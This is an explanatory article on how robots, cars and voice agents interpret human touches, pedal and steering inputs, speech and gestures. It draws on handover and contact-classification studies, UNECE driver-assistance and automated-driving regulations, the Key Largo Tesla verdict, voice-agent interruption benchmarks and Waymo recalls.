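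One rule for handing over an object makes the robot test the person's grip before letting go. When someone touches the object, the gripper moves up and down by up to 2 cm while a sensor in the wrist measures the resistance. A hand touching the object from below resists only the downward movement, while a firm grasp resists both. The robot fits a line to the forces in each direction, tracks how uncertain each line is, and picks the movements that should reduce the uncertainty most. It lets go when it is 99 per cent confident that the person can support half the object's weight and push 0.5 newtons each way.

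Li and colleagues blindfolded twelve participants so that they couldn't compensate for the robot's mistakes. Each participant received ten objects under every rule, from a set of 30 that included a toothbrush and a bottle of bleach.

| Release rule | Firm grasp at release | Workload (0–100, lower is better) | Usability (0–100, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any force above 1 newton | 67.5% | 28.9 | 67.9 |
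| Person lifts most of the weight | 65.0% | 39.3 | 56.5 |
| Robot tests the grip | 97.5% | 34.6 | 63.5 |

With the 1-newton rule, the robot mostly failed by letting go too early. With the weight rule, it released light objects too easily, after just an upward nudge, but kept holding heavy ones unless the person pulled up hard. One participant said, "I have grabbed the object but the robot is still holding it". No single setting would have fixed both faults, because a stricter rule would have made the robot hold on to even more of the heavy objects.

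Testing the grip takes time, and one participant complained that the robot sometimes took too long. Participants also rated the 1-newton rule slightly better on workload and usability, although with that rule the robot released about a third of the objects before they were firmly held. This may be because dropping an object had no consequences for them, and someone receiving a glass or a scalpel would probably rate the rule differently. The method covers only rigid objects, and a strong sideways push can make it give the wrong result because friction then resists movement in both directions.

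### An arm that yields or backs away

Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, built a system that learns to distinguish intentional from accidental contact instead of using hand-set thresholds. It ran on a Kinova Jaco2 arm with seven joints. A momentum observer estimated the external torque, and a Kinect depth camera tracked the person's body to find the point of contact.

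The system first subtracts the forces that the task should produce. Before the arm wiped a table or held a mug while someone filled it, Lippi and colleagues recorded five runs without human contact and fitted a statistical model of the expected forces. Any remaining force probably comes from a person.

Two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which are neural networks designed for time series, then process the remainder. One detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the other decides whether the contact is intentional. Both receive only the size of the estimated load at each moment, not its direction. The training data came from one user, with about 870 seconds for detection and 313 seconds for classification, and each set was split evenly between its two classes.

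The arm's response depends on where the person touches it as well as on whether the touch is deliberate. If someone deliberately pushes the gripper, the arm gives way and lets them move it. If they deliberately push elsewhere, the arm bends to accommodate them while the gripper keeps wiping. After an accidental contact, the arm backs away to restore a distance of about 40 cm. A worker can therefore push the elbow to get it out of the way, but doing so would not stop the wiping.

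For the user who had supplied the training data, detection was correct for 93.7 per cent of samples and classification for 89.3 per cent. For four new users, the figures fell to 88.7 and 81.6 per cent. The classifier mistook 27 to 34 per cent of the new users' accidental samples for intentional ones, and 11 to 15 per cent of their intentional samples for accidental ones. These ranges cover both possible readings of the paper's error table, which doesn't label the axis that holds the true class.

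If the arm mistakes a collision for a deliberate push, it may follow the force or carry on with its task when it should retreat, which is a missed stop. If it mistakes a deliberate push for a collision, it retreats from someone who was trying to guide it. As with the keypress detector, the training data was split evenly between the two classes, but contacts in real use may not be. If only one contact in ten were accidental and the error rates for new users applied to whole contacts, fewer than four in ten retreats would follow a real accident, and a worker might soon learn to stop guiding the arm by hand.

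The networks also need several samples before they can classify a contact. In a demonstration, the system recognised a deliberate push within a second. An arm moving at 25 cm per second could travel almost 25 cm in that time, which is too far if it has hit somebody. The fast detector should therefore slow or soften the arm on any contact, and the classifier's result can then determine what the arm does next.

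### Is it a person at all?

When a robot arm hits a metal frame, there is no human intention to interpret. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to use signals from a Franka Panda arm's joints to recognise what the arm has touched. Earlier systems sorted contacts into soft and hard and treated soft contacts as human, so they could mistake a rubber part for a person or a bony elbow for a tool. The new classifier distinguishes between a person (represented by a dummy arm), a PVC tube of medium stiffness, and aluminium.

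The classifier uses 200 milliseconds of data on joint torques and the differences between intended and actual joint positions and speeds. It was right in 91.1 per cent of 90 live tests and recognised the dummy arm in all 30 of its trials. It mistook one piece of aluminium and one PVC tube for a person, and confused the two materials six times. Mistaking metal for a person causes an unnecessary stop, but the opposite error could leave the robot's arm pressing on someone.

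A perfect score in 30 trials is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10 per cent. The tests also reused the arm movements from the training data, changing only where the objects stood, and they used a fixed dummy arm, which doesn't flinch or push back. The best version took a majority vote over 15 successive predictions. This required about 230 milliseconds, longer than the blocked arm in the earlier test took to come to rest. Like the intent classifier, it is therefore more useful for deciding what to do after a first reaction than for triggering one.

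### Touch as a command

A designer can also give particular touches fixed meanings, which turns some implicit signals into explicit ones. Kim (2017), in *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots*, did this with a 40 kg wheeled base. Torque sensors in its drive measured the force of a touch, and a rotating laser scanner identified which part of the person was touching it.

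When the force exceeded 5 newtons, the robot compared the touch with four stored commands and carried out the closest match. A push from the right hand sent it straight ahead, a pull made it go forward and come back, and opposing forces from two hands made it turn. The robot treated a push from the body as a collision and moved away quickly. Identifying the body part helps distinguish some touches that can't be told apart by force alone, such as a hand push and an accidental lean of the same strength.

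Kim demonstrated the commands but gave no accuracy figures. The matching rule makes certain mistakes likely, because it checks which body parts are touching the robot and then picks the nearest command, however poorly the touch fits. A person who puts a right hand on the robot for balance, pressing with more than 5 newtons, would send it forward. None of the four commands means "stop", so someone who put out a hand to hold the robot still would set it moving. The drive sensors can't register two hands squeezing the robot from opposite sides, because the forces cancel out. The system also assumes that any nearby object is a person.

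Robots with pressure-sensitive skins can recognise more gestures. *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025) describes classifiers that use features such as average pressure and duration, and newer ones that learn their own features. It notes that these methods are often highly specialised for particular gestures and sensors, so a classifier that works on one robot may not work on another.

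### Humanoids and home robots

A fixed arm can freeze safely in many poses, but a walking robot that reacts to a push also has to stay upright. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017), in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids*, argue that its reaction therefore needs especially accurate information about the contact. *SixthSense* (2026) estimates contact across a humanoid's whole body from its internal sensors, without a touch-sensitive skin. In one demonstration, the robot stands up when a person pulls its arm. But someone might pull the same arm to hold the robot back, so a system like this would also have to take the situation into account.

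*Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction* (Crowder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people touch a home robot when they want it to change what it is doing. The researchers recruited twelve people, aged 19 to 67, through flyers. In virtual reality, wearing gloves that vibrated on contact, the participants met a humanoid robot called Reachy in a living room. In one scene the robot was about to roll over their jigsaw puzzle, and in another it was putting a ball on the wrong mat. Participants could touch the robot however they liked.

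Crowder and colleagues identified nine recurring gestures in these and three other scenes. Some were brief, such as taps, pokes and hits. They recorded 5,520 performances of eight of the gestures by 18 more people. In simulations of a skin for the robot's arm, accuracy at telling the gestures apart levelled off at about one sensing point per 1.3 square centimetres. The simulated skin registered only where contact occurred, not how hard the person pressed, so it couldn't distinguish a light tap from a heavy one by force.

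In both correction scenes, the robot stopped at the first touch, whatever the gesture. This simple rule catches every deliberate touch that the sensors register, but in a real living room it would also stop the robot when a passing child or a swinging coat brushed against it. The study can't show how often that would happen, because participants touched the robot on purpose, as instructed.

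## How cars respond to the driver's hands and feet

A robot arm has to infer from the load on its joints whether a person is signalling to it. A car has clearer evidence because the driver uses a brake pedal, an accelerator and a steering wheel, each of which already controls one thing. This has allowed regulators to specify in advance much of what each action does. Under UNECE's Regulation 171 on driver assistance, the driver can override the system through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. The effect of releasing a control depends on which one the driver used.

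### Brake, accelerator and steering wheel

Braking has the most lasting effect. If the driver brakes harder than the system is braking at that moment, the system stops controlling the speed. Even after the driver releases the brake, the system may not take control back until the driver does something separate, such as pressing a resume button.

Because the car compares the driver's braking with the system's own, the same press on the pedal can have different results. Suppose the system is slowing the car at 2 metres per second squared behind a lorry. If the driver presses the pedal hard enough to slow the car at 1.5 metres per second squared, nothing changes, because the system is already braking harder. On an open road, where the system is holding a steady speed, the same press ends its speed control.

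A driver who brakes harder than the system has often seen something that the system missed or rated as less dangerous. When the driver releases the pedal, the danger may have passed, or the driver may be waiting to see what the vehicle ahead does next. A system that resumed at once could accelerate towards it. Staying off when it could have resumed is usually the less serious mistake, because the driver only loses a little speed and has to press a button.

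A driver can also override the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator harder than the system would, but in this case the system has to resume afterwards. It returns to the current maximum speed, which is either the driver's setting or the speed limit as the system reads it. A driver who has set 100 km/h can press the pedal to pass a lorry at 115, then lift off and let the car slow back to 100, because the press doesn't change the setting.

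It makes sense for speed control to resume when the driver releases the accelerator, because the release shows fairly clearly that the driver's request for more speed has ended. If speed control stayed off, the car would no longer keep its distance from the traffic ahead, and a driver who had only wanted a short burst of speed might not notice. While the driver presses the accelerator, the driver controls the speed and the assistance no longer slows the car for obstacles. Regulation 171 requires every car with this assistance to have a separate emergency braking system, which the assistance may not suppress.

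Steering overrides lane control. The force needed may not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg, which comes to 9.5 newton metres of torque on a wheel with a radius of 19 cm. This limit protects against missed stops, since a driver with weak arms or only one free hand must still be able to overpower the system. It doesn't prevent false stops, because a manufacturer can make the car yield to a much lighter pull.

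The system may also let the driver make minor corrections, such as steering around a pothole, which is UNECE's example. Manufacturers decide what counts as minor and whether lane control resumes by itself after a larger movement. They could base these decisions on the size and duration of the movement, or on whether the driver signalled first, so two cars that both meet the regulation could respond differently to the same tug on the wheel.

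Overriding one control can also affect another. The assistance is not allowed to operate above the country's highest speed limit, so accelerating past that limit can end the assistance, including its steering. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to keep the car controllable when this happens, for example by not ending lane control while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

### What is still on after a partial override

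Treating each control separately suits drivers who know which functions are running, but it can mislead those who think of the assistance as a single system that is either on or off.

Suppose a driver brakes briefly at 110 km/h and then releases the pedal. Speed control has ended, but lane control is still working, so the wheel keeps moving by itself and the car seems to be driving as before. If the road runs downhill and the car holds its speed, it will reach a lorry 50 metres ahead doing 90 km/h in only 9 seconds. A driver who expects the car to slow down may take several of those seconds to realise that it won't, and the emergency braking system is a last resort.

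The opposite mistake can happen at a motorway exit. The driver steers onto the slip road, which overrides lane control, and expects to be in full control of the car. But speed control is still on and may hold the motorway speed towards a bend. The driver can correct this by braking, but has to notice the problem first.

Regulation 171 requires the car to show whether the system or a feature is active or on stand-by. It also requires unambiguous signals and bars designs that make modes easy to confuse. These rules help most when the driver has time to look at the display. A driver who has just braked hard is probably watching the road, so a sound or vibration would be more useful than a symbol that changes colour. Turning the whole system off is simpler, because the car must not then switch automatically to any other system that keeps it driving.

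These rules come from the original text, which took effect on 22 September 2024. UNECE's first supplement took effect on 12 June 2025. A larger package, the 01 series of amendments, covers manoeuvres that the system starts and lets some systems skip requests for the driver to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary from a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists no change to the override rules. In January 2026, a UNECE working party adopted a draft 02 series. GlobalAutoRegs records Norway's reservation that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

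Hands-off driving makes it more important to know what a hand on the wheel means. In the original text, the meaning depends on the car's most recent prompt. If the prompt was to hold the wheel, a hand on the rim satisfies it and the assistance continues. If it was a direct control alert, which tells the driver to take over at once, a hand on the rim is not enough, and the driver has to steer without assistance and may have to control the speed as well.

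### Automated lane keeping and the driver's attention

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car while the person may be looking at something else. These systems work at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must still be available to take over.

In these cars, a steering input overrides lane control only if it exceeds a threshold meant to prevent unintentional override. The threshold must include both a force and a duration, and it must vary with circumstances, including whether the driver is attentive. The regulation gives no figures, so manufacturers choose their own and justify them to the service that tests the car.

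The two regulations differ because a mistaken override is more dangerous in an automated car. If a knee knocks the wheel and a driver assistance system gives way, the driver should be watching the road and can steer. An automated system that gives way could leave the car travelling at 130 km/h with nobody steering, so it needs stronger evidence before it hands over control.

A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly towards the driving task. Bayes' rule shows that a push on the wheel is more likely to be a deliberate takeover when the driver is attentive. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers who want to take over push the wheel with moderate force for half a second. Among drivers who are watching the road, suppose 1 in 100 wants to take over at a given moment, and 2 per cent of the others push that hard by accident.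 The probability that a driver who pushes the wheel wants to take over is then 0.31. Among drivers who are reaching into the back seat, suppose only 1 in 1,000 wants to take over, and 10 per cent of the others lean on the wheel that hard by accident. The probability is then less than 0.01.

The difficult case is a driver who looks up, sees a stationary lorry and wrenches the wheel before the car has detected where they are looking. A hard enough turn can still override the car, even if inattention raises the threshold. But if the car takes an extra half second to confirm the override, it travels another 18 metres at 130 km/h. A well-designed system would probably require less time as the force on the wheel increases.

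Gaze can also make a driver seem more attentive than they are. ETSC objects to new driver assistance rules that rely on the driver being "visually engaged", because eye-tracking can't show whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. For the same reason, a car that accepts a lighter pull from a driver who seems attentive may hand control to someone who isn't ready for it.

Under Regulation 157, the whole system switches off if the driver overrides the speed control with a pedal while holding the wheel, since using hands and feet together is good evidence of a takeover. If the driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel, the car keeps steering and issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over. Using the direction indicator has the same result. As with the pull on the wheel, these inputs must exceed a threshold that screens out accidental ones. The transition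 demand is a middle course like the one Horvitz built into LookOut, which asks the user when the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

| Driver's act | Driver assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control ends until the driver takes a separate action | System switches off if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise the car asks the driver to take over |
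| Presses the accelerator | Speed control pauses, then resumes | As for braking, though the car may limit the effect |
| Steers | Lane control yields at 50 newtons or less | System switches off if the force and duration exceed a threshold that depends on attention |
| Holds the wheel without steering | Satisfies a request to hold the wheel | Switches the system off only after a request to take over, or during a safe stop, and only if the driver is attentive |
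| Uses the off control | System switches off | System switches off, with safeguards against accidental use and a check that the driver is steering |

The off control is an explicit stop, but it is harder to trigger than a factory's emergency-stop button, which responds to a single action. Regulation 157 requires protection against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering, for example by checking for a hand on the wheel. These conditions narrow SAE International's expectation that a Level 3 system will disengage immediately when the user asks. They are reasonable because switching off the automated steering of a moving car, unlike switching off a factory machine, does not usually make it safer.

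The car may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input creates an imminent risk of collision. The risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared couldn't avoid the collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may also delay switching off until the danger has passed.

Suppressing the driver's steering helps a driver who swerves towards a car in the blind spot, but it hurts one who swerves to avoid something the sensors have missed if the car wrongly detects that the next lane is occupied. Whether suppression is worthwhile depends on how often the sensors are right when the driver steers against them. A good overall detection rate doesn't settle that, because such conflicts are rare and probably include a large share of the sensors' mistakes.

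### Taking over when the car has asked, and when it hasn't

A transition demand changes what the driver's next action means. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers who want to take over grip the wheel, as do 10 per cent of those who don't. If only 1 driver in 100 wants to take over, the probability that a driver who grips the wheel wants to take over is about 0.08. If the car has just issued a transition demand and 80 per cent of drivers intend to comply, that probability rises to 0.97. Regulation 157 reflects this difference by letting an attentive driver switch the system off just by taking hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand, without having to overpower the system.

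The car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It escalates the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may begin a safe stop after at least 10 seconds, or earlier if a severe failure forces it to. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

Experiments often give drivers a similar warning. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) showed participants a hands-on-the-wheel icon 7 seconds before the automation reached its limit, as a request to take over. They pressed a button in response, then drove through the hazard themselves. After the hazard, an arrow on the steering wheel showed that the car could take control again. If a participant didn't press the button, the automation ended at the limit anyway.

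That procedure suits a comparison of ways to hand over control, because the button shows exactly when each person accepted it. It reveals little about implicit signals, because the button has an agreed meaning and the participant knows a handover is coming, so the car doesn't have to distinguish a takeover from an accidental knock. The paper also notes that different activities place different mental demands on drivers, so someone writing a message may need more time to take over than someone listening to the radio.

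When a driver takes over without a request, the car's prior probability for a takeover is low, but the driver has usually seen something and may have very little time. A threshold tuned on requested takeovers, where drivers have several seconds to find the wheel and look at the road, could be too slow for someone who grabs the wheel in alarm. Designers need separate data on unrequested takeovers, including the accidental contacts that resemble them. They can't label these cases from the log alone, because a car that yields to an accidental knock records the same sequence as one that yields to a takeover, until the driver fails to steer.

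### The 2026 rules for automated driving

Draft Regulation 185, which the UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 for automated driving, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries that they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027, rather than in about a month, as UN News expected. A parallel Global Technical Regulation extends to countries such as the United States and China, but each country can decide whether to put it into its own law.

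According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Draft 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe, than on fixed pass-fail tests. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to defend their own thresholds for steering and pedal inputs, as they do under Regulation 157.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary written before the vote, gives disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. A tug on the wheel would then have no direct effect. This would prevent accidental overrides, but it would also remove the quickest way for a worried passenger to intervene, so the car would need another way for people to ask it to stop driving.

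Draft 185 sets out a deactivation procedure for passing control from the system to the user. The user has to be suitably engaged, which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal for guidance that would count the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instrument display among these areas. Under Regulation 171, looking at the instrument panel does not count as looking at the road, so the same glance could count as attention in one car and distraction in another.

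Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have since proposed changes to the procedure, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They argue that readers could take the current wording to mean that the system must begin deactivating whenever the user asks. For one class of system, they want deactivation to begin only if the car determines that the user is available to drive. The car would then reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the result was unsafe. If the user asked to take over but didn't engage in time, the car could resume driving. It would have to notify the user promptly that the handover had ended, and explain why.

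These proposals would also require the user to be physically in a position to operate the controls, instead of requiring contact with the steering wheel. That is a better test in one respect, since someone can touch a wheel while lying back in the seat. But it also gives the car more to judge before it complies, so a mistaken judgement matters more. A user who wants to take over because the car is driving badly would be relying on the same car to recognise that they are fit to drive. A monitoring system independent of the driving software would reduce that risk.

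None of these changes has been adopted. The group that will work on the next phase of the rules first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. He was on a two-lane county road in Key Largo that ended at a T-junction, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, Electrek reports, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe, according to Claims Journal (2026). The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

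Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. On this account, McGee decided to take charge of the speed when he pressed the pedal, and was therefore responsible for stopping at the junction. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla also said he had accepted responsibility "from day one".

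The plaintiffs focused on what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the name Autopilot showed a willingness to mislead people about a system that only assists them. If a driver believes the car is watching the road, pressing the accelerator signals only that they want more speed, not that they have also taken back the job of looking out for junctions, stop signs and parked cars.

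Both interpretations are consistent with the same pedal press. Tesla's describes what the press did to the car, while the plaintiffs' concerns what a driver could reasonably have thought it did. A pedal sensor can establish only the first. It also can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road, which mattered more in this case than the press itself.

Regulation 171 didn't apply to a 2019 car in Florida, and it would not have removed the problem, because it also lets the accelerator suspend speed control while the car keeps steering. But it adds a check on the driver's eyes. A car that meets the regulation has to warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, escalate the warning within another 3, and begin a safe stop no more than 10 seconds after that. At 62 mph, the car would cover about 140 metres before the first warning and 500 metres before the safe stop had to begin. The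 warnings might have made McGee look up in time, but only if he had been searching for the phone long enough to trigger them.

Under Regulation 157, the stricter rule for automated driving, the car would have prompted the driver to take over as soon as the accelerator was pressed past the threshold. It would still have had to avoid preventable collisions, even with the accelerator pressed. But the rule would not have allowed the automated system to switch on at all where McGee was using driver assistance, on an ordinary two-lane road with a junction.

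In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. That percentage doesn't show how the jurors interpreted McGee's use of the accelerator. They could have accepted that he overrode the speed control and still thought that Tesla contributed to the crash by the way it designed or described the system.

The jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, but Tesla says it would owe at most $172 million, Michigan Public (2025) reports. The two sides agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages, and Tesla says the cap is three times its own share of the compensatory damages. These figures imply that Tesla's compensatory share was about $43 million and the punitive award about $200 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is a multiple of all the compensatory damages, including the part not assigned to Tesla. In that case, the cap would be nearly $400 million and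 the full award would stand.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to reverse the judgment.

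## Speech, gestures and involuntary reactions

Speech has no fixed effect, unlike a brake pedal, which slows the car whatever the driver meant by pressing it. A driver who says "no, wait" while a voice assistant is reading out directions may be talking to the assistant, a child in the back seat or someone on the phone. The assistant should stop only if the driver is talking to it.

### When the user talks over a voice agent

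A full-duplex voice agent listens while it speaks, so it has to decide how to interpret any speech that overlaps its own. The user may be interrupting to try to take over the turn, or giving a backchannel, a short "mm-hm" or "right" that shows attention and usually invites the speaker to continue. The microphone also picks up strangers' conversations and remarks the user makes to other people.

The wording helps to tell these apart, and so does the sound, since someone who has turned away is quieter and more muffled. But most of this evidence arrives only after the person has said several words, and by then the agent has already talked over them.

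*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) compared five agents. Two were open source, Freeze-Omni and Moshi. Freeze-Omni has a separate classifier that manages turn-taking as the user's speech comes in. Moshi handles the user's speech and its own as parallel streams and learns when to yield as part of learning to talk. The other three agents were commercial services from Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

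While each agent was talking, the researchers played it synthetic speech: 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks to somebody else ("Hey Grandma, I'm fine") and 100 clips of unrelated background talk in a different voice. They made the remarks to others quieter and more muffled, and the background talk quieter still. The agent was supposed to answer the interruptions and keep talking in every other case. A language model classified what the agent did next from a transcript.

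| Agent | Answers an interruption | Time to stop talking when interrupted | Carries on after a backchannel | Wrongly answers a remark to someone else | Wrongly answers background talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 1.42 s | 80% | 58% | 63% |
| Moshi | 50% | 1.16 s | 6% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini | 33% | 2.20 s | 93% | 0% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 2.25 s | 98% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 0.23 s | 70% | 91% | 93% |

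GPT-4o stopped speaking 0.23 seconds after the user began to interrupt, when the user had said a syllable or two at most, so it was probably reacting to the sound of a voice rather than the words. It stopped just as quickly for backchannels, but then usually resumed where it had left off. A robot arm can likewise soften on any contact and classify the contact afterwards. GPT-4o's weakness was classifying what it heard. It rarely answered backchannels, but it responded to more than 90% of remarks addressed to other people and more than 90% of stretches of background talk.

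Nova Sonic made the opposite mistake. It was hard to distract, but it continued its previous response after 71 per cent of real interruptions. Gemini never answered remarks addressed to someone else, but it answered most of the background talk. The remarks often contained a clue, such as another person's name, so Gemini may have relied more on what people said than on who was speaking.

These are early agents (the GPT-4o version dates from December 2024), so the table is better evidence of the trade-off than of how well current agents perform. Developers still use the tests, for example in *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) and *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026). *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) extends the series to multi-turn conversations.

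### Continuing, adapting or yielding

The benchmark counts talking through an interruption as an error, but people often do it. Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, studied 20 hours of unscripted conversation between pairs of people. They used a language model to help find 2,591 moments when one person spoke during the other's turn. Of these, 1,896 were backchannels and only 334 were interruptions. The other 361 were what they call collaborations, such as supplying a name that the speaker was trying to remember. If an agent stopped at every such moment, only about one stop in eight would be for an interruption.

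Lu and colleagues then compared what the speaker did in a smaller set of these moments with what PersonaPlex, an Nvidia voice model, did in the speaker's place. People gave up the turn in 39 per cent of 61 interruptions. In 46 per cent they adapted, meaning they acknowledged or answered the other person and kept talking. PersonaPlex gave up the turn more often, in 51 per cent.

The difference was larger for the 66 collaborations, where people adapted in 68 per cent of cases and PersonaPlex in 35 per cent. In the rest, PersonaPlex either carried on as if nobody had spoken or fell silent, so it both missed corrections and stopped unnecessarily.

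Collaborations are hard to tell from interruptions even in hindsight. When a human reviewer labelled 60 of the moments without seeing the language model's labels, the two sets of labels differed on 11, 7 of them over this distinction. A voice agent has less information because it has to decide before it hears the end of the sentence.

The human habit of adapting to an interruption is worth copying in voice agents, because it lets the user correct a detail without stopping everything. Agents shouldn't aim to match the human figures in every respect, though. A person who talks through an interruption may just want to finish, and a voice agent doesn't have the same right to keep talking.

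If the agent also carries out tasks, it has to decide separately whether to stop talking and whether to stop acting. Suppose it is reading out the details of a train ticket it is about to buy. If the user says "the later one", it should hold the purchase at once, though it can keep talking. If the user says "okay, okay, got it", it should stop talking and buy the ticket. Lin and colleagues scored only what the agents said, so an agent could do well on their tests and still buy the wrong ticket.

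### An officer's instructions

A driverless car has to respond to people who have never used it, such as a police officer directing traffic at a junction. To obey the officer, the car must find them, recognise the gesture, work out whether it is meant for this car, and keep complying until the officer releases it.

An unfinished guidance document for the UN's draft regulation on automated driving covers instructions from "road-safety agents" such as police officers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal on the subject that the UK submitted in April 2026. Under the proposal, a system must have strategies to detect and respond to these instructions. Its examples include pulling over, giving way, not overtaking and avoiding a particular road. The agent might communicate by lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or a message on a light bar. This list of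 signals omits hand signals, which an officer in the middle of a junction mostly uses, but it isn't exhaustive.

The proposal doesn't require the car to understand every instruction by itself. If someone in the car is responsible for taking over when needed, the system may hand control to that person. A manufacturer may also rely on remote staff, or let the officer drive the car. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would make the system responsible for "detecting and responding" in all cases and delete the examples of remote intervention, because negotiators are still discussing it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a later amendment that would allow switching the system off as a response, so that somebody else can comply.

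Remote help makes sense for an instruction such as "use the other road", which may take time to interpret, but it is too slow when someone raises a hand to stop the car. The car should be able to stop by itself and then ask a person what to do next.

The instructions also differ between countries, according to another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible date for a vote on the guidance. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on emergency responders, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the public can comment until at least July 2027.

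### Stopping and staying stopped

In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic at junctions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and says the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

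Waymo's cars already had a similar problem with school buses, which in the United States extend a stop arm and flash red lights while children get on and off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that cars stopped or stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus withdrew its signal. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said the fix was in place.

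In both cases the car had responded to the signal at first, so better detection of raised hands and stop arms would not have been enough. The car also needs to retain the instruction to wait. Suppose it estimates a 95 per cent probability that an officer wants it to stay where it is, and then a lorry blocks its view. It will detect no raised hand whether or not the officer has released it. Because that observation is equally likely in either case, the estimate stays at 95 per cent under Bayes' rule. The estimate should then fall only slowly, because officers do eventually let traffic go, unless new evidence arrives, such as other cars in the same lane moving off.

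Some signals to stop aren't in any rulebook. On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind its patrol cars on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars until officers closed the gap. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls first meeting one of these "traffic breaks" when a police car weaved across the lanes with its lights on. Hogan didn't know what it was called but slowed down and stayed behind. The flashing lights have an agreed meaning, but a driver has to infer from the weaving that nobody should pass.

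### When the person is not the user

Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The thresholds from the keypress example show why the answer depends on what the person wants the car to do.

Suppose a stranger at the roadside waves both arms at a car in a quiet street. If we rate the harm of an unnecessary stop at 2 and the harm of driving on into a real danger at 100, the car should stop as soon as the probability of danger passes 2 per cent. The stranger's authority matters very little, because any passer-by may have seen a child behind a parked van. Now suppose the stranger waves the car through a red light. If we rate waiting unnecessarily at 2 and driving into crossing traffic at 100, the car should go only if it is more than 98 per cent sure that doing so is safe, so a uniform counts for a lot.

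Stopping for any stranger's gesture would let someone halt a driverless car to harass or rob the passenger. A human driver can judge the person's manner and drive away. The car could limit the harm by treating a stranger's gesture as a reason to pause and check its surroundings, and by contacting remote staff if the road is clear but the person won't let it leave. It also shouldn't stop abruptly on a motorway when someone waves from a bridge.

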